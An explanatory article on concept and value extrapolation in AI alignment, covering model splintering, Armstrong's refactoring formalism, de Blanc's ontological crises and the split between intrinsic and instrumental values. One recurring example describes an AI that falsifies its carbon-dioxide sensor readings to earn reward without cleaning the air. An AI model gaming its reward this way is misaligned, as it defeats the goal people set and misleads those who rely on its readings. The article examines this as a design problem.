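# Concept extrapolation and value extrapolation in AI alignment: which concepts need extending when the model of the world changes

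## What concept extrapolation and value extrapolation mean

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. People have to express a system's goals in concepts such as "death", "harm" or "happiness", which fit the situations people have met so far. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to new situations where its old meaning no longer determines what it covers. Value extrapolation is narrower and extends only the concepts on which a goal or a set of preferences depends. Stuart Armstrong, the researcher who drew this distinction, holds that alignment needs only value extrapolation.

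### The example of death

In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) introduce the subject through the history of the word "death". They write that before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. The definition worked because a stopped heart was easy to check and came with the other signs of death: the person never responded again, and the brain began to decay. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be out of bed the next day. An AI police officer using the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for the "deaths" they cause. People have since redefined death as brain death, and now call the old meaning "clinical death". If doctors one day learn to rebuild brains, the definition will have to change again.

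A *feature* is one property that a description of the world can include, such as whether a heart is beating or a brain is decaying. A *world-model* is the set of features an agent uses to describe the world, along with its expectations about how those features are related. The older world-model included the expectation that a stopped heart stays stopped. A *concept*, such as "death", is a label for a cluster of features that usually occur together. A *reward function* defines what an agent should pursue by scoring situations according to their features. A very simple one would subtract one point for every death.

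When the features of death always occurred together, nobody needed to ask which mattered most. Transplant surgery made the question necessary, as does the opposite case, in which a patient's brain has died but a ventilator supplies oxygen and the heart keeps beating.

An idea from Armstrong's essay *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* can explain why the old definition of death could fail without anyone concluding that transplant patients had died and come back. Armstrong, whose main example is dogs, separates a definition from what he calls a distinction, a test that tells members of a category from everything else a person expects to meet. Someone who had seen only small black dogs, and no other small black things, could pick out every dog by the test "small and black". In a wider world that test would include black rocks and exclude white poodles. The concept this person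 had formed from examples of dogs would more plausibly grow into the ordinary concept of a dog. If death follows the same pattern, "the heart has stopped" was only a test, and people could see that it gave the wrong answer because they had a fuller idea of death to compare it with. Brain death may be a better test, but still only a test, since future medicine could overturn it too.

### The four definitions

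Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman at first used one or two names for several ideas. In March 2022 they separated the ideas into four terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the example of death |
|---|---|---|
| Model splintering | Features or concepts that hold in one world-model break down on the move to another | "Death" stops picking out a clear set of cases once a stopped heart no longer means a lost patient |
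| Value splintering | Model splintering leaves a reward function, goal or preference invalid or ambiguous | "Prevent deaths" could forbid a heart transplant or recommend it, depending on which feature counts as death |
| Concept extrapolation | Someone extends a feature or concept from one world-model to another | "Death" comes to mean brain death |
| Value extrapolation | Concept extrapolation applied to a value, preference, reward function or goal, and to the concepts on which it rests | "Prevent deaths" becomes a goal about brains, and a successful transplant counts in its favour |

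Extrapolation repairs a concept that has splintered, or broken down. Franklin and colleagues think a good repair preserves as much of the concept's meaning as possible, and that almost every concept will eventually need one. Human concepts, except those that can be stated mathematically, refer to collections of correlated features, and those correlations can fail. People can therefore often describe the same breakdown in several ways. One doctor might say that the concept of death broke down, while another might say that death stayed the same but lost its link with the heart. The definitions don't require choosing between these descriptions.

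It is not entirely clear what has to change before a concept splinters. The definition in the table refers to a change in the world-model, whereas Franklin and colleagues refer to a change in the environment, through technology or for other reasons. In the case of death, both changed. But the model can also change alone, as it did when physicists adopted relativity to describe a universe that had always been relativistic.

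A change in the AI's own abilities can have the same effect. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI whose reward depends on the atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration measured by a network of sensors. As long as the readings are accurate, "low readings" and "clean air" are interchangeable as goals. Once the AI finds a way to falsify the readings, the two goals differ, and people wanted only clean air. The AI could be described as having learned a new fact about the sensors or as having gained a new power over them. Armstrong discussed a similar case in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a September 2022 interview on the alignment research podcast AXRP, and regarded either description as a good one. Under both descriptions, a goal stated in the old terms no longer determines how the AI should behave in the new case.

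### One concept in two systems

Extending the concept of "death" counts as value extrapolation when the concept is part of an AI's reward function, as it would be for an AI tasked with preventing deaths in a hospital. The AI's actions then depend on how it defines death. With the old definition, it would obstruct every heart transplant, and it might keep a brain-dead patient's heart beating for years and count this as a success. Franklin and colleagues would want such a system to safely extend "prevention" as well as "death", because new technology can make it possible to prevent deaths in ways nobody considered when setting the goal.

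A program that files death certificates does well if it puts each one in the right folder. Doctors decide who has died. If the legal definition of death changes, the program receives different certificates but files them the same way. The concept of death has splintered without splintering the program's goal, so no value extrapolation is necessary.

That answer holds only while someone else applies the concept. Suppose the program reads hospital monitors and decides when to open a death file, and that opening one stops the patient's pension. It now needs a concept of death that works in transplant cases, even though its reward function may still reward only correct filing.

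Franklin and colleagues describe value extrapolation in two ways, and this case shows the difference. They use the name when a concept is "critical to our values", and people care about death whatever the computer's job is. They also define it as the extension of a value, a reward function or an agent's goal, which ties it to what a particular system pursues. The two descriptions differ only when the reward function omits something people care about in the system's work, as the filing program's omits the patient. A designer who looked only at the stated goal would conclude that "death" needed no attention.

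In the AXRP interview, Armstrong calls value extrapolation a subset of concept extrapolation that includes the concepts on which values, reward functions or preferences are based. On this view, "we don't have to extrapolate every single concept", only those closely related to human values. His argument depends on separating what people care about for its own sake from what they care about only for its results.

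### From a repainted car to a new physics

Armstrong told AXRP that the cases that call for extending a concept lie on a continuum, from small changes to large ones. At one end is a car painted a new colour. It is still a car, and the extension is so obvious that nobody notices making it. At the other end are changes of *ontology*, the basic kinds of thing that a world-model contains. In extreme cases, it may be quite unclear how to carry an old concept across. Many ordinary cases fall in between. Parliaments spend much of their time clarifying legal concepts for situations that earlier laws did not foresee, as Franklin and colleagues point out, and dictionaries revise their entries for similar reasons.

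The size of a change in the world-model is a poor guide to how hard it will be to extend a concept. Relativity altered the basic picture of space and time, but Armstrong thinks that the concepts it disturbed, such as energy and inertial mass, each had in effect one successor. "Temperature" had at least two: the physicist's quantity, which is the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and the sensation of heat and cold, which now belongs to neuroscience. Armstrong sees no real modern continuation of "air" and "fire" as the Greeks used them, although their prediction that a stone will sink in a pond still holds.

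Moral concepts belong on the same continuum. In his slides *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong sets moral claims such as "honour is vital" beside the progression from Aristotle's physics to Newton's, and then to relativity and quantum mechanics. Someone raised to defend honour who later thinks in terms of reputation, integrity and social status has to work out which of these the old commitment was about.

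Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* when the data a system meets in use differ statistically from its training data. Franklin and colleagues treat model splintering as a related problem, and the two overlap largely but not completely. If a hospital starts to admit older patients, it will see more deaths, but the old and new definitions of death may still agree on every one. Transplant surgery also changes the data, but it adds cases on which the definitions disagree. Counting how often such cases occur does not settle which definition to keep.

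*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems that change the world they operate in. It argues that helpfulness becomes a different concept in a world with AI-generated misinformation, rather than the same concept with new statistics. One could object that "helpful" still means the same thing and only the list of helpful acts has changed, but an AI that learned the list would have an outdated one in either case.

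### How the terms developed

Armstrong described model splintering in 2020, while working at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In much theoretical work on AI, researchers start from an ideal reasoner with a complete set of hypotheses and study how closely a real system approximates it. Armstrong proposed studying the step from one imperfect model to the next instead. He reasoned that people have no perfect account of their values to approximate, but do have some skill at extending the account they have. His proposal included a formal definition of splintering, which a later section explains.

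By early 2022 the emphasis had moved from how concepts break down to how to repair them. Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on value extrapolation; the EA Forum's *Aligned AI* page dates its launch to February 2022. His announcement, *Why I’m co-founding Aligned AI*, presents value extrapolation as necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. The four definitions followed in March, partly because the founders wanted to show that the idea was useful beyond learning human values. The September interview made explicit that most concepts can be left alone.

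The 2023 primer by Franklin and colleagues collected the terms and gave more weight to change over time. It calls continual learning, or retraining on new data while a system is in use, essential to concept extrapolation. Armstrong and Gorman used the terms again that September, with colleagues at Aligned AI, in *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about agents that learn the wrong goal in a simple video game. It defines "model splintering" and "concept extrapolation" in close connection with the difference between training and test environments, with little role for the larger questions about ontology.

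### Coherent extrapolated volition

"Extrapolation" had an earlier, different meaning in the field. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's volition. Extrapolating it means working out what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. The meaning of "diamond" stays the same, and Fred is wrong only about where the diamond is.

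Suppose an AI starts describing the world in terms of some new physics and has to decide which arrangements of matter count as diamonds. Value extrapolation addresses this kind of problem, which is absent from Fred's story. Knowing exactly what is in both boxes would not help Fred solve it. Armstrong suggested on AXRP going back to the environment in which people first collected diamonds, where their preferences were clear, and extending the concept from there without sudden reversals.

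Yudkowsky also allows the person to change. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by that wish once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He then looks for agreement among the volitions of all humankind. The definition of value extrapolation does not require an improved version of the person, or specify whose values an AI should serve or how to combine them.

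The two projects overlap in places. Yudkowsky's Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, so anyone who wanted his considered view on how to program one would first have to extend many of his concepts. Armstrong mentions idealised human feedback, in which people's own standards decide what counts as an improvement, as one possible way of choosing between extensions. But he told AXRP that there is no true essence of human value to reach, and he would accept any of a family of extensions that people could live with. Yudkowsky's proposal, by contrast, depends on wishes that converge, and if they prove too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

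## How a reward function is carried into a new model of the world

When doctors adopted brain death as the definition of death, they had to apply the goal "prevent deaths" to the new definition. In 2020 Armstrong proposed mathematics for describing such changes. It represents the old model of the world, the new one and the link between them, and it includes a test for whether a goal written for the old model still has one clear meaning in the new one.

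### What a model contains

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features, such as the pressure in a room or the momentum of a particle. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values that the model is supposed to cover. Q gives the probability Q(E₁ | E₂) that the world is in one group of environments, E₁, given that it is in another, E₂.

Armstrong wanted a definition broad enough to cover very different kinds of theory. Some theories predict the next moment from the present one. Others calculate one present quantity from the rest, and general relativity limits the shapes that space-time can have. In all of them, knowing some facts narrows down others, and Q describes how, using probabilities. Armstrong allows a model to leave some of these probabilities undefined. For example, the ideal gas law gives the temperature of a gas from its pressure, volume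 and amount, but it does not give the pressure from the volume alone.

A feature may take several values in an environment, or none. White light, for example, has many frequencies and no height. A feature gets its meaning mostly from Q, not from its label. Temperature and frequency are both positive numbers, but Q distinguishes temperature by capturing how it varies with pressure and volume.

E is part of the model because every model has limits. Newton's mechanics fails at extreme speeds and in extreme gravity, so its E contains only environments where relativistic and quantum effects hardly matter. A reward function R gives a score to each environment in E, but not to anything outside it.

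### Refinement and refactoring

A new model M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗} is a refinement of M if it covers everything M covered and is at least as good by some criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q takes new environments back to old ones. It must send at least one new environment to each old one, and may send many. Some new environments may have no old counterpart, so q applies only to part of E∗, which Armstrong writes as E₀∗. To compare the two models, he takes a question posed in the old one, replaces each old environment with all the new ones that q sends to it, and works out the answer with Q∗. M∗ is a refinement if these answers are at least as good as Q's.

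Armstrong's example is the physics of gases. Under the ideal gas law, pressure times volume is proportional to the amount of gas times its temperature, and all gases behave alike. The van der Waals equation corrects for the space that the molecules take up, which differs from gas to gas. He therefore adds a fifth feature, the volume occupied by one mole of the molecules. (The full equation also needs a number for how strongly the molecules attract each other.) The old model treats a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure as one environment, while the new model distinguishes them. The map q drops the molecular volume, so it sends both to "a litre of gas" in the old model. Averaged over the different gases, the new equation is at least as accurate as the old, so the new model is a refinement.

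Now suppose that a controller earns a point for every hour that it keeps the pressure in a tank below a limit, and that an engineer replaces its ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation. Armstrong calls a reward function R∗ on the new model a *refactoring* of R if it agrees with R wherever the old model applied:

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) for every e∗ in E₀∗.

The obvious refactoring here makes the reward depend on the pressure, regardless of which gas is in the tank. The controller predicts pressure better than before, and its goal is the same.

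The equation determines R∗ on E₀∗ but not elsewhere. If a new model only describes familiar situations in more detail, R has exactly one refactoring. But E∗ often includes environments with no old counterpart, and R∗ can assign those any scores and still satisfy the equation.

### Bleggs and rubes

The main worked example uses two kinds of object that Armstrong borrowed from Yudkowsky. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that do not glow in the dark and contain palladium. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. The first model has only two features, colour and texture, and its reward function counts rubes by counting red objects. A refined model adds shape and glow.

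Let "red", "smooth", "cube" and "dark" each equal 1 when an object has the property and 0 when it does not. Every rube has all four properties and every blegg has none. So any reward of the form

α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

gives each rube one point and each blegg nothing, and is a refactoring of the original. "Count the red objects" is one such reward and "count the cubes" is another. The weights can even be negative. Armstrong gives the mixture cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red, whose weights add up to 1 although redness counts against an object.

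| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Count cubes | Count dark | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Training covers only rubes and bleggs, and even a million more of them would not help anyone choose between the columns, but a red, furred, dark cube would. It earns a point for its colour, its shape and its darkness but none for its texture, and the mixture gives it 1 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The blue cube is more worrying because the mixture gives it 2 points, twice as many as a real rube, so a robot that pursued the mixture would earn more by painting its rubes blue.

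The same mixture does no harm in ordinary work. Armstrong considers a system that can see only the colour of some objects. Red has a weight of −1, but the system learned Q where red things were always smooth, dark cubes. When it sees red, it therefore infers the other three properties and calculates a reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, which is correct. As long as the correlations in Q hold, the wrong sign on "red" has no effect, and testing in the same conditions would not reveal it.

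A reward splinters when the new model includes situations that can happen and on which reasonable readings of the reward disagree. Adding detail to a model does not always cause this. Suppose a better instrument shows that some rubes are reddish-purple and some bleggs are bluish-purple. The colour feature now has four values instead of two, but if the reward counts both "red" and "reddish-purple", the readings still agree on every object. Blue cubes also do not splinter the reward as long as they have probability zero.

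### How much depends on "natural" and "simple"

That depends heavily on the word "reasonable", and Armstrong needed a substitute for it. If any disagreement between refactorings counted, every reward would splinter at every step. For example, if one more ordinary rube is added to a world of a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, "count the red objects" and "count the red objects except the new one" are both refactorings. They agree on every old object but disagree about the new one. Anyone could invent a similar rule for any change in the world, including the passing of a few seconds.

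Armstrong therefore considers only *natural* refactorings. R∗ is natural if it approximately matches R on the environments that the old model covered, and if it can be stated simply in terms of new features that are themselves simple. The new model splinters R if R has at least two natural refactorings that differ by more than some tolerance. In an earlier technical version, he used a slightly wider definition, under which a reward splinters whenever it lacks a *unique* natural refactoring. That definition also covers rewards with no natural refactoring, and a goal about "air" in the ancient Greek sense may be an example.

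Armstrong admits that the terms are "weaselly". Under a strict tolerance, one furred cube among a trillion objects splinters the reward. A loose tolerance allows such exceptions, which would suit a factory but not a hospital, where an exception is a patient. He suggests replacing the yes-or-no test with degrees of splintering. *Reward splintering for AI design* sketches a way to measure them. Each candidate reward gets a weight, with more weight for rewards that are closer to the labelled training data and simpler to express. The system then compares how well it could do on each candidate separately with how well it could do on the weighted mix.

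Suppose a robot can build one object, and the readings "count red" and "count smooth" get equal weight. If it has a red, smooth shell, it can satisfy both readings at once, so the gap is zero. If it has only a red furred shell and a blue smooth one, it could score 1 on either reading alone but at most 0.5 on the mix, so the gap is 0.5. Disagreements between the readings therefore add to the gap only when they force the robot to choose. Armstrong proposes that the system should treat the reward as seriously splintered once the gap passes a threshold, which again somebody has to set.

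Simplicity is harder to define than tolerance because it depends on the features used to write the rule. In Armstrong's example, a new model has a feature either for temperature or for how far the temperature is from the standard one. "Keep everything at the standard temperature" is a very short rule with the second feature and a longer one with the first. Two systems with the same data could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a reward has splintered, simply because they describe the world with different features.

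A preference for simple rules can also exclude the right one. One commenter imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting robot should leave them alone, so the correct reward contains the kind of exception that Armstrong's definition is meant to exclude. The commenter thought that deferring to people might solve this, if the robot tracked enough features to detect that the display case mattered. With a feature for "on display", the exception becomes easy to state and might well count as natural.

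The refactoring equation rules out rewards that contradict the old scores, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining rewards to choose. That choice depends on a measure of simplicity, which Armstrong does not specify.

### When a feature splinters and the reward survives

Armstrong applies the same definition to features by constructing an artificial reward for each one. For "smooth", the reward is 1 for anything smooth and 0 for everything else. A feature splinters if its artificial reward does, and a model splinters if at least one of its features does. Special relativity, for instance, splinters "total rest mass" and therefore Newtonian mechanics. Concept extrapolation can be needed for any feature in F, but value extrapolation is needed only when R has splintered.

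A set of 100 objects contains 25 of each combination of red or blue with smooth or furred, and the reward is one point for each red object, for a total of 50. To check whether the reward could depend on texture, we can write it for each object as a·red + b·smooth, where red and smooth are 1 if the object has that property and 0 if it doesn't. The red furred objects each earn 1, so a = 1, and the blue smooth objects each earn 0, so b = 0. Counting red objects is therefore the only reward of this form that fits.

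Suppose "smooth" turns out to combine two properties, hairless and glossy, which went together in all 100 objects. Then a batch of hairless but matt objects arrives. "Hairless" and "glossy" are both simple continuations of "smooth", but they classify every object in the batch differently, so the feature has splintered, and so has the model. The reward is unaffected, because a red object in the new batch still earns a point and a blue one does not, however "smooth" is extended.

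If there are instead 50 red smooth objects and 50 blue furred ones, counting red objects still gives 50 points, but the only condition on the weights is a + b = 1, so the reward could have been about texture all along. When "smooth" splits into "hairless" and "glossy", there are three simple candidates for what the reward counts: red, hairless and glossy objects. A blue, hairless, matt object scores 0, 1 and 0 respectively. The meaning of "smooth" can now affect the reward, so someone has to settle it or establish that only colour ever mattered.

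"Count the red objects" describes both rewards equally well in English. Armstrong's test treats them differently because it uses only the scores a reward gives to environments, not the designer's words. This is sensible for a reward learned from labelled examples, but a designer who wrote "red" and meant it knows something that the scores do not contain.

The order in which a system's model is extended can affect which reward function it ends up with. Suppose a system represents only colour, and all the red objects in training are cubes. When it moves into the wider world, the natural extension of its reward is "count red", and it just as naturally keeps counting red after it learns to represent shape. If it had instead gone straight from training to a model with both colour and shape, "count red" and "count cubes" would have fit equally well. The two-step system settled on colour because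 it could not yet represent shape. Armstrong concludes that an AI should check for splintering by comparing its newest model directly with the training environment, rather than relying on a series of earlier extensions.

Even a feature that the reward depends on can splinter harmlessly. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, an AI earns reward when people click a button to say they were happy with an interaction. It then starts to notice smiles, and finds that smiles and clicks almost always go together. The reward might be about either, but the AI doesn't yet need to know which, because increasing one increases the other. The reward splinters once the AI has met enough smiling people who leave without clicking and enough bored people who click at random.

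A reward function can also need extending when the features it uses still apply. Armstrong describes an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker, with rewards for making people happy and for enforcing the law. In training, every case involves only one of these aims. Then a case arises in which the AI can enforce the law only by making someone unhappy. Both features still apply, but the rewards from training don't determine how to combine them. Armstrong counts this as splintering. A designer who checked each valued concept separately would find nothing wrong, so the check has to include the rule that combines them.

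More knowledge can also reunite the parts of a divided reward. The same AI might form a concept of what its programmers approve of, see happiness and law enforcement as two instances of it, and infer a reward that covers cases where the two conflict.

### Translating a whole model at once

An older approach starts by translating the entire model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may contain no atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis because the agent cannot plan until it has worked out what its old goal means in the new model.

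De Blanc's models are finite. Each has a list of hidden states, a table for each action of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table of the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. A utility function, which serves as the reward function, assigns a number to every state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a translation φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

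To find φ, de Blanc also uses a translation in the opposite direction, φ⁻¹. If one translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and translated states should lead to similar sensor readings. He adds up the mismatches using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and has a computer search for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

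De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The search got stuck at several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. That run matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and it split the new middle location almost equally between the two old inner locations, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

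The result is harder to accept if the agent has a different goal, such as standing in the second location from the left. With de Blanc's numbers, the second of the five locations would have a utility of 1 and the middle one a utility of 0.503, although nobody decided that the middle location was about half as good. In the new model, "second from the left" can be read in two ways, one that includes the middle location and one that does not, and the procedure averages them. Armstrong's test is meant to detect this kind of disagreement so that the agent can respond to it.

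Translating everything also takes a lot of computation. Even in the corridor, the computer had to fit two tables of 20 probabilities each to carry over a goal about one location. The tables grow with the number of states, which rises quickly as models become more detailed. A model with 20 yes-or-no features can have about a million states, and a table linking two such models would have about a trillion entries. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models.

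The quantity that de Blanc minimises does not include the utility function, so a mismatch in a state that people care about counts the same as a mismatch anywhere else. The best overall translation could therefore blur a distinction the goal depends on, because doing so improves the fit in many states that nobody values. However, one translation works for any goal stated in the old model, and people do not have to label examples from the new one. This would be useful if the goal were likely to change often.

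At the end of his paper, de Blanc suggested that programmers could instead use a single large model, assign utilities to only some of its states and have the agent generalise to the rest. Armstrong's refactoring is close to this, where E₀∗ is the part that already has scores. His map q is cruder than φ because it has to assign the middle of the corridor to one old location or leave it out. In *Generalised models as a category* he later allowed any relation between old and new environments, so one new environment can be linked to several old ones. The middle location could then be linked to both of its old counterparts without anyone having decided its value.

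One could try to avoid translation by defining the reward on features that never change. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal recommended this as good and common engineering practice, saying the reward should refer only to readings from the agent's physical sensors and commands to its motors, which remain however much the rest of the model improves. De Blanc had considered a similar idea, a goal that refers only to what the agent perceives, and found it unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate the signal, as with the carbon dioxide sensors. In Armstrong's terms, "low readings" and "clean air" are two natural refactorings that agree in training, and defining the reward on the sensors selects "low readings" in advance.

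### Distribution shift and underspecification

Armstrong presented splintering partly as a way of studying distribution shift, but the same commenter thought the connection was weak. Suppose a classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs learns to go by colour, and is then shown a white cat. It will probably misclassify the cat. But its inputs are still images of 100 by 100 pixels, its outputs are still "cat" or "dog", and its probabilities are the same as before. The commenter proposed distinguishing between a system encountering unfamiliar data and a system changing its own features as it learns.

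Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since methods for dealing with one problem might work for the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. Designers worried about unfamiliar data can improve the agent's surroundings or help it detect that it has left the training distribution. If they are worried about changes in the agent's features, they can design the learning system to make dangerous changes less likely. The commenter agreed that once something has gone wrong, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong said he was most interested in what the agent could do for itself, ideally without anyone switching it off.

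The formalism does cover the white cat, because the set of environments, E, is part of the model. Armstrong's technical version lists "environment extension" as one type of refinement, in which the features stay the same and E grows. By this definition, the classifier has a new model as soon as it has to handle pictures of white cats. That is consistent, but it stretches the ordinary sense of "world-model", and the commenter's practical point still holds. An agent that acquires a new feature can use that as a signal to check its reward, but the classifier has no such signal, so something or someone has to notice that the pictures have changed.

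The distinction matters less for deciding which concepts need extending, because in both cases we have to determine whether the old examples were about colour or something else.

Another commenter asked whether splintering was just a new name for things machine-learning researchers already study, especially underspecification. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* says underspecification occurs when two models are about equally accurate on validation data but may rely on different features, such as shape and texture, and so make very different predictions on unfamiliar data. The comment has no reply from Armstrong.

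Concept extrapolation overlaps heavily with work on underspecification. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) describes training sets of models in nearly identical ways, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting point and the order of its data. Changing the seed had no practical effect on standard validation performance, and the researchers tested whether the models would still differ in important ways. In the blegg factory, one run might end up counting red objects and another counting cubes, which would be a clear case of underspecification.

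The commenter also mentioned the Rashomon effect, the existence of many distinct models with nearly equal predictive performance. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts its causes into statistical ones, such as small samples and noise, structural ones, such as unobserved variables, and procedural ones, such as the limits of the training algorithm. The blegg ambiguity is closest to the structural kind, because neither more rubes and bleggs from the same factory nor a better algorithm would reduce it. However, all four variables are observed in the refined model, and the ambiguity arises because they never vary separately.

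Armstrong adds a comparison between two models. A reward can splinter under one refinement of the model and stay clear under another. For example, the reward for counting red objects stayed clear when rubes turned out to come in two shades. The comparison can also reveal ambiguities about properties that neither people nor the AI had noticed in training. Suppose a sorting system learns to detect what is inside the objects. It then finds that every rube in training contained palladium and every blegg vanadium, but that many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. "Count the objects with palladium" is now another simple reading of its reward. Retraining with a hundred random seeds on the original data would not have produced that reading if the data recorded only the outside of each object. A sorter that never learns to look inside has the same ambiguity in its reward but can't detect it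 from its own model.

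## Why concepts valued only as means can be set aside

In Armstrong's formalism, a feature can splinter without affecting a reward that does not depend on it. His case for value extrapolation applies this to the large class of concepts that people care about only because of what they lead to. He defended the idea in an interview on the AXRP podcast against objections from its host, Daniel Filan.

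### The blockchain and the bank balance

Filan's example was the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of payments in the digital currency Bitcoin. Computers keep adding blocks to it, so an AI learned everything it knows about human wishes when the chain was shorter than it is now. Filan pointed out that any concept has one extension that stays the same when the next block is added and another that flips to the opposite. He asked whether this meant that model splintering was happening constantly.

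Armstrong said that it was. The range of possible extensions is huge and growing, he said, but the range of useful and acceptable ones is not. Filan then asked whether the example made the task impossible. A new feature of the world may be irrelevant to people, like one more block, or extremely important, as if something had switched off everyone's consciousness. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the difficulty, since people see the difference at once but use human judgment to do so.

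Armstrong later narrowed the task, saying that he was thinking mostly of value extrapolation and that "no one cares, or very few people care, intrinsically about blockchains". So nobody has to decide how to extend the concept of a blockchain. Filan replied that the AI would still have to know what to do about his bank balance as the chain grew. Armstrong called this "mostly an empirical question". The AI should find out what Filan wants from his balance, and how the balance is connected to the blockchain is then a matter of fact.

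### Means and ends

Armstrong's answer relies on the old philosophical distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes a thing's intrinsic value as the value it has "in itself" or "for its own sake". A thing has instrumental value if it helps someone get something else. On the website AskPhilosophers, Solomon (2010) gave the example of money, which would have no value if people couldn't use it to buy things they really want.

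Everyday language blurs the distinction. In a 2007 post, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky observes that people use "want" both for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin. But the wish to give her penicillin depends on a belief about medicine. A brother who came to believe that penicillin would kill her would fight to keep it away from her, but would want her to live just as much. Yudkowsky uses the term "terminal value" for something people want regardless of what it leads to.

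To keep means and ends apart, he describes a simple decision-maker with a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that scores the outcomes, and a table of how likely each outcome is after each action. In the example, the utility is 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies, and she lives with probability 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. That is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so the decision-maker chooses penicillin.

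Penicillin is worth giving only because the table links it to survival, and none of these numbers is a value for penicillin itself. If new evidence swapped the two probabilities, the best action would change but the utility function would stay the same. Yudkowsky concludes that, for a fixed utility function, instrumental value is "strictly dependent on beliefs-of-fact".

Parfit (1984) makes a similar division among desires in *Reasons and Persons*. He sets aside "derived desires", which are desires for mere means to fulfilling other desires. His example is someone who wants to go to a library merely to meet a librarian. Once a friend has introduced them, he has no unfulfilled desire. If the library had meanwhile become a website, nobody would need to decide whether visiting the site counted as going to the library.

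### The argument in symbols

Armstrong did not set out his argument formally in the interview. The version below is a reconstruction from his remarks and the formula for expected utility.

Let v stand for the features that people value intrinsically and z for all the other features in the AI's world-model. If the utility u depends only on v, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ_v u(v) P(v | a),

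where the sum covers every way the valued features could turn out. The other features matter only when the AI works out the probabilities:

P(v | a) = Σ_z P(v | z, a) P(z | a).

The AI considers each way the other features could turn out after the action, estimates how likely each result for v would be in that case, and takes the weighted average of those probabilities.

If the AI replaces z with a better set of features, its probabilities change, and its choice of action may change too. But u(v) does not depend on z, so the utility function doesn't need rewriting, and the AI doesn't need to translate the old features into the new ones. An ancient Greek sailor who cared only about staying afloat could have switched to modern physics without deciding what in it corresponds to the element "air". De Blanc's method, by contrast, looks for a translation of every state in the old model.

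Suppose an AI manages a man's savings. He cares about money only for the sake of security, which for him means being able to pay for food and rent. The utility is 1 if he is secure and 0 otherwise. In the AI's first world-model, he is secure with probability 0.9 if his balance is high and 0.1 if it is low. The AI can leave the money where it is, with an 80% chance that the balance stays high, or move it to a new account where the balance is certain to be high.

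The AI then discovers that "balance" covers both funds that shops accept and funds that they refuse. The man is secure with probability 0.9 if he has a high balance in funds that shops accept, but with probability only 0.1 if shops refuse his funds, however high the balance. The new account holds funds that shops refuse.

| | Leave the money | Move the money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high balance | 0.8 | 1 |
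| Expected utility before the discovery | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility after the discovery | 0.74 | 0.1 |

Moving the money goes from being the best action to the worst after the discovery. The utility function does not change, and nobody has to decide whether refused funds are part of a person's "real" balance.

The same calculation works if the AI is unsure whether shops will accept the funds. If the probability that they will is q, moving the money has an expected utility of 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. This exceeds 0.74 only if q is above 0.8. The AI can improve its estimate of q by asking shops, which makes the question empirical in Armstrong's sense.

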